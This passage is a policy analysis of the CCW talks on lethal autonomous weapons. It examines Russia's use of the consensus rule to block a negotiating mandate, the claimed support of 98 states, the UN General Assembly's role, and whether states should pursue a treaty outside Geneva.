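At the end of the talks, Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". The second objection is odd because the talks were held under a treaty formally called the Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons. The head of Russia's delegation reportedly said that he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. Some delegates suspected that this was a tactic. Either way, Russia did not have to show that any particular rule would harm its defence, because no particular rule was under discussion.

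Under the final decision, the expert group will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The group's previous mandate was to formulate "elements of an instrument", so it may now draft the instrument itself. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, and the Swiss foreign ministry called the decision a "significant step forward" and said the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the glass could be half full or half empty.

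The Swiss account of the drafting is fair, but the undecided legal status matters more to the sovereignty objection than the choice between "elaborate" and "negotiate". A state that wants full discretion can help write even a demanding standard, as long as it can insist two years later that the standard is not binding.

### Ninety-eight states and the General Assembly

Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots published a count titled *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the 98 more cautiously, as states supporting *or open to* negotiating a binding instrument. The difference is important because a government can be open to negotiations and still reject the resulting treaty. If all 98 are parties to the CCW, they make up just over three quarters of its members.

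The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so no single country can block a resolution there. Its 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons called on the CCW's parties to work towards completing their set of elements "with a view to future negotiations", which is less than the 98 countries were counted as supporting. A government could vote for it without saying whether the future text should be binding, what control it should require, or when negotiations should start. An Assembly majority is therefore good evidence that governments want the talks to produce a result, but much weaker evidence that they would accept a benchmark for their own armies.

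The resolution also sends the matter back to the CCW, where one state's objection can block it. Russia had voted against the General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024, but they passed anyway. In Geneva, its objection was enough to remove the word "negotiate" from the text.

### Consensus before any rule exists

The principle of consent protects a state from being bound by a treaty it has not joined. Consensus in the CCW protects it much earlier, because a government can object to the agenda, the mandate, each paragraph of a draft, the report and the finished protocol. If the protocol is adopted anyway, the government can still decline to join. Declining affects only its own obligations, while the earlier objections also limit what other states can agree among themselves within the CCW.

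The procedure favors states that want discretion, because without a rule each state sets its own standard of human control. These states get what they want when talks fail. Austria can also block a text, but that would bring about the result it most wants to avoid. In November the majority preferred a treaty mandate to a weak one, and a weak one to none, while Russia could accept having none. That helps explain why, in Løvold's account, the majority made one concession after another during the night.

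Russia presumably also wanted to avoid a complete collapse of the talks, because supporters could then have taken the subject to a forum where Russia has no veto. That may be why it accepted "elaborate" at all. If so, the majority's bargaining power depends on other governments believing that it might leave the talks.

Consensus also lets a state shape a rule it never intends to follow, since no government has to accept a protocol it helped to weaken. In the worst case, supporters agree to a looser text to persuade Russia and the United States to join, and the two countries still stay out.

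### Staying in the CCW or leaving it

The best argument for consensus is that rules change little without the main military powers. A treaty among countries that neither build nor use autonomous weapons would restrain almost nobody, and the countries that design these weapons largely determine how much control their buyers' soldiers will have. A modest standard that the United States, Russia and China applied might protect more civilians than a strict one they ignored. These three countries have sometimes accepted limits under the consensus procedure, as they did with the protocol on blinding lasers. In CCW talks, drafters must also answer practical objections, such as Singapore's about air defence, before they fix a rule.

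Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* (2026) warns that a "ban or bust" view of success can hide points on which states already agree. The debate over the control measures partly supports this, since the United States considered several of them mandatory and the ICRC did not demand direct control of every weapon.

But this defence assumes that the major powers will eventually accept a rule, and there is little evidence that they will. FIIA cites innovation, military advantage and the wish to preserve their status as the reasons for the great powers' reluctance. None of these is likely to weaken by 2028. The drafts also became less specific about targets and engagements as the objectors pressed their case, so in another two years everyone may accept a text because it requires nothing new.

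Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people will have to act outside the CCW. They could call their own conference, as they did for landmines and cluster munitions, or use the General Assembly, as they did for the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international arms sales. Governments drafted that treaty with the major powers present. When Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on it in 2013, the Assembly adopted the same text by a vote.

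A treaty negotiated outside Geneva could restore what the Geneva drafts lost, such as the restriction to objects that are military by nature. It would also give outsiders an agreed standard for criticising a six-hour search over busy roads, even if the attacker had not joined the treaty. Its effect on weapons would depend on which governments took part. France, Germany and Italy, which have large arms industries, joined the October call for negotiations. If they accepted a standard, their manufacturers would have to build weapons that could meet it, at least for their own armed forces.

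Governments that support negotiations in the CCW might not join a treaty without the major powers. Supporting the CCW negotiations carries little risk for them, because Russia is likely to block the talks and a text adopted there would probably bind more of their rivals. Poland and the Baltic states have just left the Ottawa landmine treaty, which Russia never joined, because they no longer wanted to accept limits that their neighbour refuses. Other European governments might hesitate for the same reason, so probably far fewer than 98 states would join.

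States that want a benchmark can take part in the expert group in 2027 and 2028 while drafting their own text, starting from the definition and control measures the group has already discussed. Preparing an alternative would also give them more influence in Geneva, because Russia's veto would matter less if they could reach an agreement elsewhere. If they leave the group early, they lose the chance of an agreement with the major powers. But if they wait until the end of 2028, many more armies may already have bought weapons that a strict standard would forbid.
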